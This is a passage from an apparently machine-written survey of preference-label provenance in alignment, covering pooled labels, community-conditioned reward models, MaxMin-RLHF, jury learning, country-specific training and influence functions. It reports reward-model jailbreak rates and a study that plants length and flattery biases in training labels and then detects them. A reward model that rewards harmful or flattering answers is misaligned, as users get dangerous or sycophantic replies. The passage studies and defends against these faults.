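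All these figures are for the worst possible population, so they don't predict how much a real developer would lose. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ran a small test using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on the comparisons, and used held-out ratings to check how satisfied each group would be. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.08 with a method that used group membership and could serve different coffees to different groups. That means the worst-served group got roughly 78% of the satisfaction it would get from its best single choice under the first method, and 93% under the second. They also prove that group records don't improve the worst case if membership is unrelated to what people prefer.

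### Pooling labels given under different instructions

Anthropic's public dialogue data preserve part of the record, so they can be used to test the effect of pooling on real labels. Labellers picked the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, with no indication of which instruction applied to each comparison.

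They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on harmless prompts, the model scored the answer that labellers found more helpful above the other one.

| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
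|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases. Labellers in the harmlessness half had been told to avoid such answers, but a detailed reply to a dangerous question can look very helpful, and the pooled labels did not indicate when each standard applied. A developer with a record of the instructions could train a separate reward model for each standard and decide how to combine them.

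Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a way to detect hidden context in pooled labels. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the pooled ones. A developer can treat a low $r^2$ as a warning that something is missing, but can't tell from it whether the cause is the instructions, the labellers' backgrounds or ordinary inconsistency.

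The range of scores is useful even when the reason for it is unknown. When the team judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the jailbreak rate for pooled labels fell to 13.4% in the better of two versions, and helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%. This method makes the model avoid answers that some labelers strongly oppose. That suits safety, but it could also suppress an answer that a minority needs and others dislike, such as the information about Pell Grants.

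### What a community's name is worth

Kumar and colleagues ran the first large test of what happens when a model is given the name of the community its labels came from. They used ComPRed, their dataset of over a million Reddit pairs. They put the subreddit's name in front of each question for some models and left it out for others. Leaving it out pools the subreddits within each of five subject areas.

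The researchers first trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and checked how often these predicted the comment that voters preferred. They then tuned language models with DPO, with and without subreddit names. They gave GPT-4 the subreddit's name, a question and two answers, and asked it which answer would get more upvotes there. Finally, they gave the model trained with names the name of a random subreddit from the same subject area.

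| Subject | Reward accuracy without the name | Reward accuracy with the name | Wins for DPO with names over ordinary DPO | Wins for a random name over the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

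Adding the forum's name improved the reward models' accuracy by about 1 point at most, but it made more difference to the answers. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, someone on a conservative forum asked for a news source that is correct about 90% of the time. The ordinary DPO model recommended CNN, the New York Times and the BBC, among others. The model given the forum's name suggested Reason, National Review, Bloomberg and Fox News.

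The comparison with random community names is the cleanest evidence that the model had learned something about particular communities, because it uses the same model and changes only the name. Responses generated with the wrong name lost to those generated with the right one in all five subject areas, most clearly in politics.

The win rates over ordinary DPO are harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues also compared both models with a third, trained only to imitate each subreddit's preferred comments, with the names included. In politics, DPO with names beat this third model 61.95% of the time, and ordinary DPO beat it 61.42% of the time. The two rates were within 1 percentage point of each other in every subject area. If including the names made answers much better overall, the gap should have been larger. The judge was also given the subreddit's name, so it may have favored answers that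 matched its own idea of what a conservative or a feminist would say.

Human judges also compared the models' answers to 239 questions from eight subreddits, with three judges per question. Kumar and colleagues couldn't recruit enough members of each subreddit, so they hired Reddit users who resembled the members, such as women for AskWomen. Those who didn't know a subreddit spent 5 to 10 minutes reading it first. The judges preferred the model with names 46.5% of the time and ordinary DPO 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The gap was widest for the conservative forum (50.6% against 27.6%), while the results for history were mixed. Judges also flagged more of the ordinary DPO model's answers as gibberish or repetitive (18.8% against 14.2%), so part of the preference may have been for fluent text.

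### When the question already reveals the community

These differences are much smaller than the one between groups A and B, partly because those groups judged the same two answers to the same prompt, which rarely happens on Reddit. A question about string theory probably comes from a physics forum, so a model can learn what physicists like without seeing the forum's name. The name should help most when the question could have come from any forum, like the one about news sources.

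Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to predict the subreddit from the question alone. The more confident the classifier was in the right subreddit, the less likely the model with names was to beat the comparison model (p = 0.004). But the effect was small. If the classifier's probability for the right subreddit fell from 90% to 0.9%, the regression predicts that the win rate would rise from 57% to only about 60%. Predictable questions therefore explain only part of why the name adds so little.

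Two other features of the test limit the gain. The ordinary models pooled only subreddits on related subjects, so the experiment didn't measure what is lost by mixing subjects as different as cooking and politics. Even with subreddit names, the reward models were right only about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that much of the voting depends on things no model could predict from the text.

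### Later tests

A later study, *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), also found that knowing the community helps a little. It used 75,000 Reddit comments from 15 subreddits and tested whether models could tell comments in the top 5% of their subreddit's scores from those in the bottom 70%. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5.

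When Goyal and colleagues trained the best type of model on all 15 subreddits together, it scored 0.73. When they trained a separate copy for each subreddit, the copies averaged 0.74. Each copy had only about a fifteenth of the data, so the small gap understates the value of a community's own labels. Logistic regression, a simpler method, improved more with separate training, from 0.65 to 0.69.

Goyal and colleagues also gave two small language models more information for predicting votes. Adding the subreddit's name and description raised the AUROC by 0.01, from 0.65 to 0.66 in one model and from 0.64 to 0.65 in the other. Adding the comment being replied to raised it by another 0.05 in both.

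*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) suggests that recording only a community's name may not be enough. It tested 17 existing models on picking the reply that a subreddit would prefer, usually from four options, with questions from 6,919 subreddits. The best model was right 40% of the time. Models did better with a summary of the community's values than with basic facts about the subreddit, and better still with its conversations. They also did worse on small communities. A model has probably read a lot by and about a large forum, so the forum's name is informative, but the name of a small one may give it almost no information.

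Neither study repeated Kumar and colleagues' main experiment, in which they tuned models to write answers with and without names, so the evidence that names slightly improve prediction is stronger than the evidence that they improve the answers.

### Reweighting, auditing and correcting the data

A developer who knows where labels came from can adjust them later. Suppose group A makes up 40% of a chatbot's users but gave 70% of the labels. Counting each of A's labels 0.57 times (40 divided by 70) and each of B's twice (60 divided by 30) lowers the share for answer 1 from 0.66 to 0.42. The score gap changes from +0.66 to −0.32, so the model favours answer 2. Survey researchers call this poststratification, and Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, recommend collecting information about labellers partly to make it possible. Reweighting can't help a group that gave no labels,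 and if a group gave only a few, its weighted result will depend heavily on a handful of people. It also doesn't settle which weights are fair. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, observe that gathering preferences by group still leaves open how to combine them.

The record also lets researchers check which qualities each group rewards. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much 19 qualities, including humour, politeness and respect for tradition, mattered in each of 45 subreddits. AskHistorians favoured long answers, support forums favoured empathy, and MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of following orders too literally, favoured sarcasm. Without the subreddits' names, a researcher could estimate only the average effect of sarcasm across the same votes, and that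 average might be close to zero.

Some audits also need several people's labels for the same pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, the two experts who judged each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. If the dataset had kept only one merged expert label per pair, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule would have decided about half of those labels, and people using the data could not have identified which ones.

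HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, originally gave only the average of several people's scores. According to Xu and colleagues, a later version includes the individual scores, which show where people disagreed. But it still doesn't identify the labellers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which aims to give less weight to unreliable labellers, therefore had to use each score's position in the list as a stand-in for a person, although the third score for one answer and the third score for another may come from different people. The method still improved results.

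A developer may find out that some labels are bad, perhaps because one group of contractors misread the instructions or workers on one platform let a chatbot choose for them. If each label has a record of its source, the developer can remove that batch or collect it again. Otherwise, they have to keep the bad labels or throw away the good ones with them.

People who change their minds about taking part may be unable to withdraw their preferences. A Reddit user can delete a comment, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no way to make a trained model unlearn the associated preference. The lack of identifiers in ComPRed protects people's privacy, but it also means the dataset alone can't show what one person contributed, even if that person asks to have their data removed.

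## How can training use the origin of labels, and whose labels should count?

A developer who knows where labels came from can use that information in training. The simplest way is to put the community's name in the prompt, as Kumar and colleagues did with subreddits. Other methods give each group its own reward model, predict how individual labellers would choose, or train a separate model for each country. These methods need different records, and each one builds in a judgment about whose preferences should take priority.

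### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train one reward model per group and then tune a single language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_g(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$. At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the model to raise it.

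In the earlier example, group A gave 70% of the labels and the pooled model nearly always gave answer 1. If A scores answer 1 at +1.1 and answer 2 at −1.1, and group B does the reverse, B's average score under pooling is about −1.1. A's larger share of the labels makes no difference to the max-min objective, which pushes the model towards giving each answer half the time, so that both groups average 0. If there were a third answer that both groups scored at +0.5, the model would learn to give that one.

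The method doesn't require anyone to name the groups. If the dataset has an identifier for each labeller, a clustering procedure can find them:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each labeller to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the assignments settle.

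In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated the labellers by following written descriptions of two opposed preferences. The procedure sorted every simulated labeller correctly after four rounds. Real people would be much harder to sort because their preferences overlap.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on data that mixed the two groups' preferences in different proportions. The table shows how often these models predicted each group's choices, and how often the tuned language models beat the original when GPT-4 judged by that group's preferences.

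| Training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

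Even at a 2:1 ratio, the pooled reward model predicted the smaller group's choices slightly worse than chance. The 1:1 row is the fairest comparison for MaxMin-RLHF because the procedure for finding groups started from an even mix of people. MaxMin-RLHF did better there for both groups, with most of the improvement in the second, but the test used only 50 prompts.

Comparing groups' scores is also difficult because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 100 to all of group A's scores would make B the worst-off group at every step. A developer therefore has to set a common zero point, for example by giving the original model's answers an average score of 0 in each group. *MPO* (2025) also reports that competing objectives make training unstable and that several reward models take more compute to train and run than one.

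### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer decide the balance between groups. Their system, which rates how toxic online comments are, first learns to predict how each labeller in the dataset would rate any new comment. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury of these labellers, such as six women and six men, or four Black jurors among twelve.

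For each comment, the program randomly draws labellers who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict. If three juries average 1.2, 1.4 and 3.0, the verdict is 1.4, so one unusual jury has little effect. The spread of the averages shows how much the verdict depends on which members of a group happen to serve. The program can also find the smallest change to the seats that would reverse a verdict.

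Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset implied. Using them changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody.

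The experiment tested a classifier, but a similar jury could score a chatbot's answers and supply the reward in RLHF. This would require an identifier for each labeller and a record of every characteristic that might define a jury seat. A developer who later decides to include parents or religious people can do so only if someone asked the labellers about parenthood and religion. The software does not fill a seat when too few labellers fit its description.

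### Personal weights for a few preferences

A developer can also fit the model to each person but limit what may vary. Movva and colleagues did this with the features they had found in Community Alignment, such as whether an answer uses paragraphs or a list. Their equation for predicting a choice gives each labeller $a$ a separate weight for feature $j$:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a}\, z_j + \gamma\,\ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

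As before, $z_j$ is how much more of the feature answer A has, and $\ell$ is the difference in length. In the second part, personal weights vary around an average, $\beta_j$, with standard deviation $\tau_j$. A large $\tau_j$ means that people disagree about the feature. $\tau_j$ was 0.42 for paragraphs versus lists and at most 0.22 for every other feature.

The researchers estimated the average weights from people who had labelled few conversations. For each of the others, they started with the average, adjusted it using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations, and then predicted the person's remaining choices. Personalising only the preference for paragraphs or lists improved AUROC by up to 1.1%. With few conversations to learn from, choosing ones whose answers differed sharply in format worked better than choosing at random.

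A gain of 1.1% is small, but it comes from a single feature. The method also needs no demographic data, only a record of which labels came from the same person.

### Training by country

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built training data for 20 countries without asking anyone to compare two answers. They started with the Integrated Values Survey, which has responses from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They kept the 41 of its 59 groups of related questions that concern how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. They then selected 100 respondents per country, matched to the population by sex, age and education.

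A language model wrote five everyday dilemmas for each respondent and each group of questions. Each dilemma came with one answer that fitted the person's survey responses and one that opposed them. In one, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred answer advises against it. A second step expanded the answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply. Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 500,000 pairs in total, although multiplying 2,000 people by 41 question groups and five dilemmas gives 410,000.

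The survey respondents never saw these dilemmas, so each label depends on an AI model's interpretation of a respondent's survey answers. In a manual check of 50 pairs, 98% followed the respondent's views. A few had details that didn't belong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

The team used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with about 18,000 pairs per country. They tested the models against a different source, the GLOBE study of managers in 62 societies, which places each society on nine scales such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. The models answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini placed their answers on the same scales. The team measured error as the average distance between a model's position and its country's.

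| Method | Error compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|
| Tell the model which country the user is from | 1.4% to 6.3% lower, not significant |
| Give the model the country's GLOBE scores | Inconsistent, often no better |
| Train on Community Alignment's labels from that country | Moderately lower for India, no gain for Brazil |
| Train on PLURAL | 15.7% lower (Japan) to 27.7% lower (India) |

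Community Alignment's labels did worse even though there were more of them, about 54,000 for India and 33,000 for Brazil. One reason may be that its labellers chose the answer they liked, often for its format, while every PLURAL pair contrasts two values. The survey responses also mattered. In a test for India with about 5,000 pairs per method, data based on invented Indian personas lowered the error by 7.0%, while PLURAL data lowered it by 18.1%. The gains depended on the model, and for Brazil two Qwen models improved by only 6.7% and 6.0%.

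People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. They picked the PLURAL model's answer over the untuned model's 66% of the time (72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the difference wasn't significant). In India and Brazil combined, people picked the PLURAL model's answer over that of the model trained on Community Alignment 57% of the time, which wasn't significant either. These tests used the 36 prompts on which the AI judge had scored the two models furthest apart, so people would probably notice less difference in ordinary use.

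The five tuned models were also much more alike than the five countries. The average distance between two countries' GLOBE profiles was 0.494, compared with 0.089 between two tuned models, or 18% as much. Some of the improvement may therefore be a shift away from Llama's usual answers that all five models share. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles, such as the Indian model against Brazil's, would show how much of the improvement is specific to each country. The training method accounts for part of the similarity, because models that learned to imitate the preferred answers kept up to 30% of the variation between countries.

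### Individuals or demographic groups?

Depending on the method, a label's origin is a person, a group of people who choose alike, a demographic category or a country. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model improves when its input includes which person gave a rating, and how much when it includes that person's age, gender, race and education. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment.

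The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating of a text. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the labeller's demographic details, an arbitrary identifier such as "72", or both. In tests on new texts rated by labellers from the training data, demographic details improved predictions slightly in all five tasks. Identifiers improved them much more, and adding demographic details to the identifiers brought no further gain.

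The result changed when the test used people the model had never seen. Identifiers could not help, because a new person's number carries no information. Demographic details barely helped either, which suggests the model had not learned how groups such as older women or Black graduates tend to rate texts. If it had, it should have been able to apply that to new members of those groups.

To find out what the model had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues separated labellers with a unique combination of demographic details from those who shared theirs with others. Nearly all the benefit was for people with unique combinations. The model had apparently used descriptions such as "a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" to identify individual labellers whose ratings it had memorized.

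This is compatible with Ali and colleagues' finding that demographic groups rate answers differently on average. Those differences can matter when thousands of ratings go into a model, but they are so small that knowing a labeller's gender hardly helps predict their rating. Demographic data are useful for checking whether a dataset resembles a population and reweighting it if not, but they are a poor substitute for a record of which labels came from the same person. With both, a developer can group individuals in whatever way a question requires, which isn't possible if the dataset keeps only group averages.

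Other evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which demographic details improved predictions and identifiers made them worse. The labellers in their own study were all in the United States, where most would share a language and many reference points. Differences between countries might be easier to learn. The four attributes they used also leave out religion and politics. Finally, their labellers rated single texts, which is related to choosing between two chatbot answers but not the same.

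Learning about an individual takes many labels. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained each decision. Given one judgement and its explanation, a classifier identified which of the four had written it 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.4% when the researchers averaged 50 of a person's judgements. A bare choice between two answers contains less information than a written explanation, so recognising someone would probably take more than 50 choices. Labeller identifiers are therefore most useful in datasets where each person labels many examples.

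### What the labeller's judgement is for

Designers with a perfect record of who preferred what would still have to decide whose preferences a model should follow. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this depends on why the designers ask people for labels. Labellers can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

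Suppose a user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election. One answer says Joe Biden won, and the other declines to take a position. Of 100 labellers, 60 choose the answer that names Biden and 40 choose the refusal.

If the labellers are extending the designers' judgement, the split shows how well they understood the company's policy. If the policy is to stay out of disputes about elections, 60 people made a mistake, and the company can overrule them, retrain them or drop them from the pool. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote the instructions and settled the hard cases.

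If the labellers are providing evidence, the value of their labels depends on what the developer wants to know. When the question is which answer is accurate, a few people who know the subject provide better evidence than a crowd, and 40 people who prefer a refusal don't cast doubt on an official result. But the developer may instead want to know what a community considers acceptable. In that case the 60–40 split is the information the developer needs, and reducing it to a single winner would discard it.

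If the labellers have authority, the majority has decided that the chatbot should name the winner, and the company should comply even if it would have preferred the chatbot to stay silent. Coyne thinks authority suits this prompt. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether a widely used chatbot should say so is a political choice that the public has a stake in.

Each role requires different labellers, a different question and a different record:

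| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who reliably agree with the designers | Which answer best fits company policy? | The policy and its version; each labeller's agreement with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, which answer is accurate? | Qualifications and past accuracy |
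| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here accept this answer? | How the sample was drawn; group membership; every individual response |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Should the system give this answer? | How the panel was drawn; what the company agreed to be bound by; the votes and the rule for counting them |

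The questions in the table are adapted from Coyne's, and the last column follows from what Coyne says each role requires. Most preference datasets record too little to show which role their labellers had. Coyne argues that labellers often can't tell either. If they are told only to choose the more helpful and harmless answer, one person may try to guess the company's policy while another gives a personal opinion. They are then answering different questions, although their labels look the same in the data.

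A company can't claim that a panel speaks for the public if it removed the members who disagreed with its staff. Low agreement between labellers is a warning sign when they are applying a policy or checking facts, but it is expected when they represent a divided population. Coyne warns that a company could present its labellers as independent while keeping control, and so appear to share responsibility for harm when that responsibility is still its own.

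Coyne advises separating the qualities that labellers judge and choosing a role for each. Tone can follow the designers' taste, since the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Judging medical accuracy requires evidence about facts, while judging offensive words in song lyrics requires evidence about community standards. This approach would require several labelling processes and more computing power, and it leaves open how much each quality should count when they conflict. Coyne replies that training on a single combined score already sets those weights without anyone discussing them.

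The methods described earlier fit these roles only loosely. Coyne treats jury learning as an example of authority because it makes explicit whose views decide. But Coyne also requires a random or representative panel, and in jury learning the developer picks the jury. A jury that a company designs to match its idea of a fair outcome seems closer to an extension of the company's judgement. Gordon and colleagues describe a scenario in which members of an online community help choose the seats, which would give the result a better claim to authority. Max-min training builds in a principle of fairness that no labeller voted on. The question of whose views should decide mostly doesn't arise with personal weights, because each user's labels affect only that user's answers.

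### Objections

A model that adapts to its users could tell them what they already believe. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this risk and limit personalisation to preferences that can't produce an echo chamber, such as for lists or paragraphs. This makes the gain smaller, as they say that less transparent methods may predict choices better. In practice, the developer also has to decide which preferences are harmless.

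Training by country or group risks stereotyping users. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this risk when a model treats every user as typical of their country, but argue that ignoring national differences also erases something real. Their data preserve much of the variety among respondents within each country, but they built and tested their five models to match a national average. They asked human evaluators which answer was typical of the country, so an answer could win by matching a cliché. One Japanese participant said that the country values harmony but that they personally cared more about "individual expression and human diversity". The team defends the question by arguing that its sample was too small to represent a nation's personal views. Jury learning avoids part of the problem by predicting individuals' judgments and showing where each juror stands within their group.

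Separating communities can also leave majority rule in place within each community. A reward model for group B still pools the labels of everyone in group B, and max-min training protects only the groups that the developer or the clustering procedure has identified. Making the groups smaller helps until each has too few labels to learn from. Coyne defends majority rule on the grounds that people have reason to accept losing a vote if they have other chances to win. This defence works when majorities shift from question to question, but not for a minority that loses on nearly every question. Coyne suggests that in such cases group membership may justify giving some labels extra weight.

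The hardest objection is that some judgements arguably shouldn't depend on the group. If a survey respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, or that bribery can be justified, PLURAL contains answers supporting that view. Agarwal and colleagues say they chose not to impose their own values and leave such conflicts to the people who train models. The models they tuned barely moved towards the relevant countries' positions on gender equality, possibly because Llama's earlier safety training limited the change. Max-min training has no safeguard against this either. If the group that is worst-off at a given step wants the model to help with violent requests, the next update will favour that group.

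Movva and colleagues found the pairs in the LMArena data where visitors had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and reversed up to 1,000 of those labels. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. With the reversed labels, it scored 46.2%, and its performance on other skills stayed about the same.

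In Coyne's terms, reversing votes treats the visitors as an extension of the developer's judgement, whatever they thought they were doing. Reversing votes is easier to defend if the developer sets the limits in advance. Coyne's account allows for this, because a panel's authority can be limited and its decisions must still reflect a reasonable view of what counts as harmful. A company could rule out help with violence before it recruits anyone, then accept the panel's decisions on everything else. It would need to keep the original votes alongside the corrected labels so that others could see where and how often it had overruled people.

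## Can a model's behaviour be traced back to particular labels and labellers?

When a model flatters its users or helps with a violent request, its preference labels may be the cause. A developer can look for the responsible labels by estimating each label's effect mathematically, changing suspect labels and retraining, or leaving some labellers out and comparing the results. These methods can identify harmful labels in a reward model's training data, at least when the developer already knows which fault to look for. Researchers have learned much less about individual labellers, and few have traced the effects of labels through to a finished language model.

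### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how single data points affect a result. To apply it to preference labels, a developer trains a reward model in the usual way and then chooses some target examples, which are preference pairs that show the behaviour of interest. The influence of training pair $i$ on the targets is

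$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell_i$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the training pair's loss, which gives the change in that loss as each parameter changes. Extra weight on the pair moves the parameters in the opposite direction.
- $H$ is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves. Multiplying by its inverse makes the estimated movement small wherever the other data hold a parameter firmly in place.
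- $\nabla L_{\text{target}}$ converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the target examples.

Giving a pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the targets if the pair's influence is positive, and better if it is negative.

Take a reward model with a single parameter, $w$, which it adds to the score of the longer answer in each pair. Half the training labels favour the longer answer and half the shorter, so training settles on $w = 0$. Now consider one label that favours a longer answer. Its gradient is −0.5 and the Hessian is 0.25. If the target is a pair in which the shorter answer should win, the target's gradient is +0.5 and the label's influence is

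$$-(0.5) \times \frac{1}{0.25} \times (-0.5) = +1$$

In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, counting this label twice would raise the loss on the target by about 0.001. If the longer answer should win in the target pair, the target's gradient is −0.5 and the influence becomes −1. Whether the label is harmful or helpful therefore depends on which answer is treated as correct in the target pair.

Real reward models are harder to analyse. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped, which isn't true of large neural networks. The Hessian is also far too big to compute. Min and colleagues used an existing approximation that replaces it with products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, this reduces the storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes and the computing time from about 29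 hours to 11. They tested whether the method could find bad labels they had planted, because nobody can compute exact influence values to compare against for a model of this size.

### Finding planted labels

The team planted two biases in separate sets of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data (HH-RLHF). For the length bias, they used pairs that people had judged for helpfulness. They selected a fifth of these and reversed the label wherever people had chosen the shorter answer, which changed 6.56% of the labels in the set. For the flattery bias, they used pairs from the helpful-online portion, because flattery is more common in models that have had extensive RLHF. Two language models rated how flattering or agreeable each answer was, and the team reversed some labels so that the more flattering answer was marked as preferred, which changed 4.17% of the set.

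They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set and calculated every pair's influence on a set of target pairs. For length, the targets were 2,629 separate pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, and for flattery, they were 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less flattering one. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random planted label looks more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Guessing would give 0.5.

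| Method | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence of the reward model in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty of the reward model about the pair | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the target pairs (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the target pairs (nearest neighbours) | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The two distance methods compare the reward model's internal activity on a training pair with its activity on the targets. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the more helpful answer in each pair, and treated a disagreement with the label as a sign of bias. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions caught more of the planted labels than either model, with a lead over GPT-4o of 5.3% for length and 14.8% for flattery.

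Even with an AUROC of 0.8, people would still have a lot of labels to check. To catch 80% of the labels planted for length, the detector would also flag 34% of the others. In total it would flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only one in seven of those would have a planted label. For flattery, it would be about one in sixteen. Influence scores are therefore useful for choosing which labels people should review first, but too unreliable to justify deleting a label or blaming the labeller.

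Some of the false alarms may have been labels that were already wrong in the original data. The team then calculated influence on the original data, with no labels reversed, and took the 100 pairs that did the most harm on the length targets. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the answers without seeing the labels. They thought 47 of the 100 labels were wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. For the flattery targets, the figures were 55 and 33. The judges disagreed with a third of the random labels in that second comparison, so they were probably recording differences of opinion as well as mistakes. The gap between the samples is therefore more informative than either count.

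### Why the targets decide what is found

When Min and colleagues searched for the length bias with the opposite targets, pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, the AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Labels that favour length help a reward model predict other choices that favour length, so the formula scored the planted labels as some of the best in the dataset. The one-parameter example changes sign for the same reason.

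The targets also have to resemble the training data. Short preferred answers from HelpSteer2, whose prompts come from people's conversations with ChatGPT, gave an AUROC of only 0.620. Quantity matters less, since for length, about 50 well-chosen pairs worked nearly as well as the full set.

A developer can therefore find only the faults that someone has thought of and illustrated with examples. If nobody suspects that a reward model gives lower scores to any response that mentions sustainability, nobody will write target examples that reveal it. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the target examples with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, such as malice. This reduces the risk of finding training examples that merely share a target's wording, but someone still has to choose the concept.

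Choosing the targets also means choosing whose judgement counts as correct. Min and colleagues made this explicit in a simulation with two labellers, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. Both score answers by adding up the same four ratings, which real people had given to answers in HelpSteer2, but they weight them differently:

| Labeller | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
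|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.04 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Bob (one of five versions) | 1.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 3 |

Suppose one answer has ratings of 4, 4, 1 and 1, and a wordier, less accurate one has 3, 4, 2 and 3. Alice's totals are 6.1 and 4.9, so she prefers the first. Bob's are 14.5 and 22.5, so he prefers the second.

Bob labelled 8,218 training pairs and Alice labelled 432 target pairs. The program calculated how much each of Bob's labels helped or harmed a reward model's predictions of Alice's choices. It then looked for the weights that best separated the helpful half of his labels from the harmful half, and gave Bob those weights. Bob and Alice had agreed on about 73% of the training pairs before the adjustment, which raised their agreement by 15.8%. The two distance methods lowered it.

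The simulation shows that a small set of expert labels can reveal how someone else's standard differs. But a real labeller can't simply replace their weights with new ones, and a real expert and non-expert would probably also disagree about how correct or coherent an answer is. The calculation also counts every difference from Alice as Bob's mistake. If Bob stood for a community with its own tastes, the same procedure would measure how far that community differs from the expert and then remove the difference through training.

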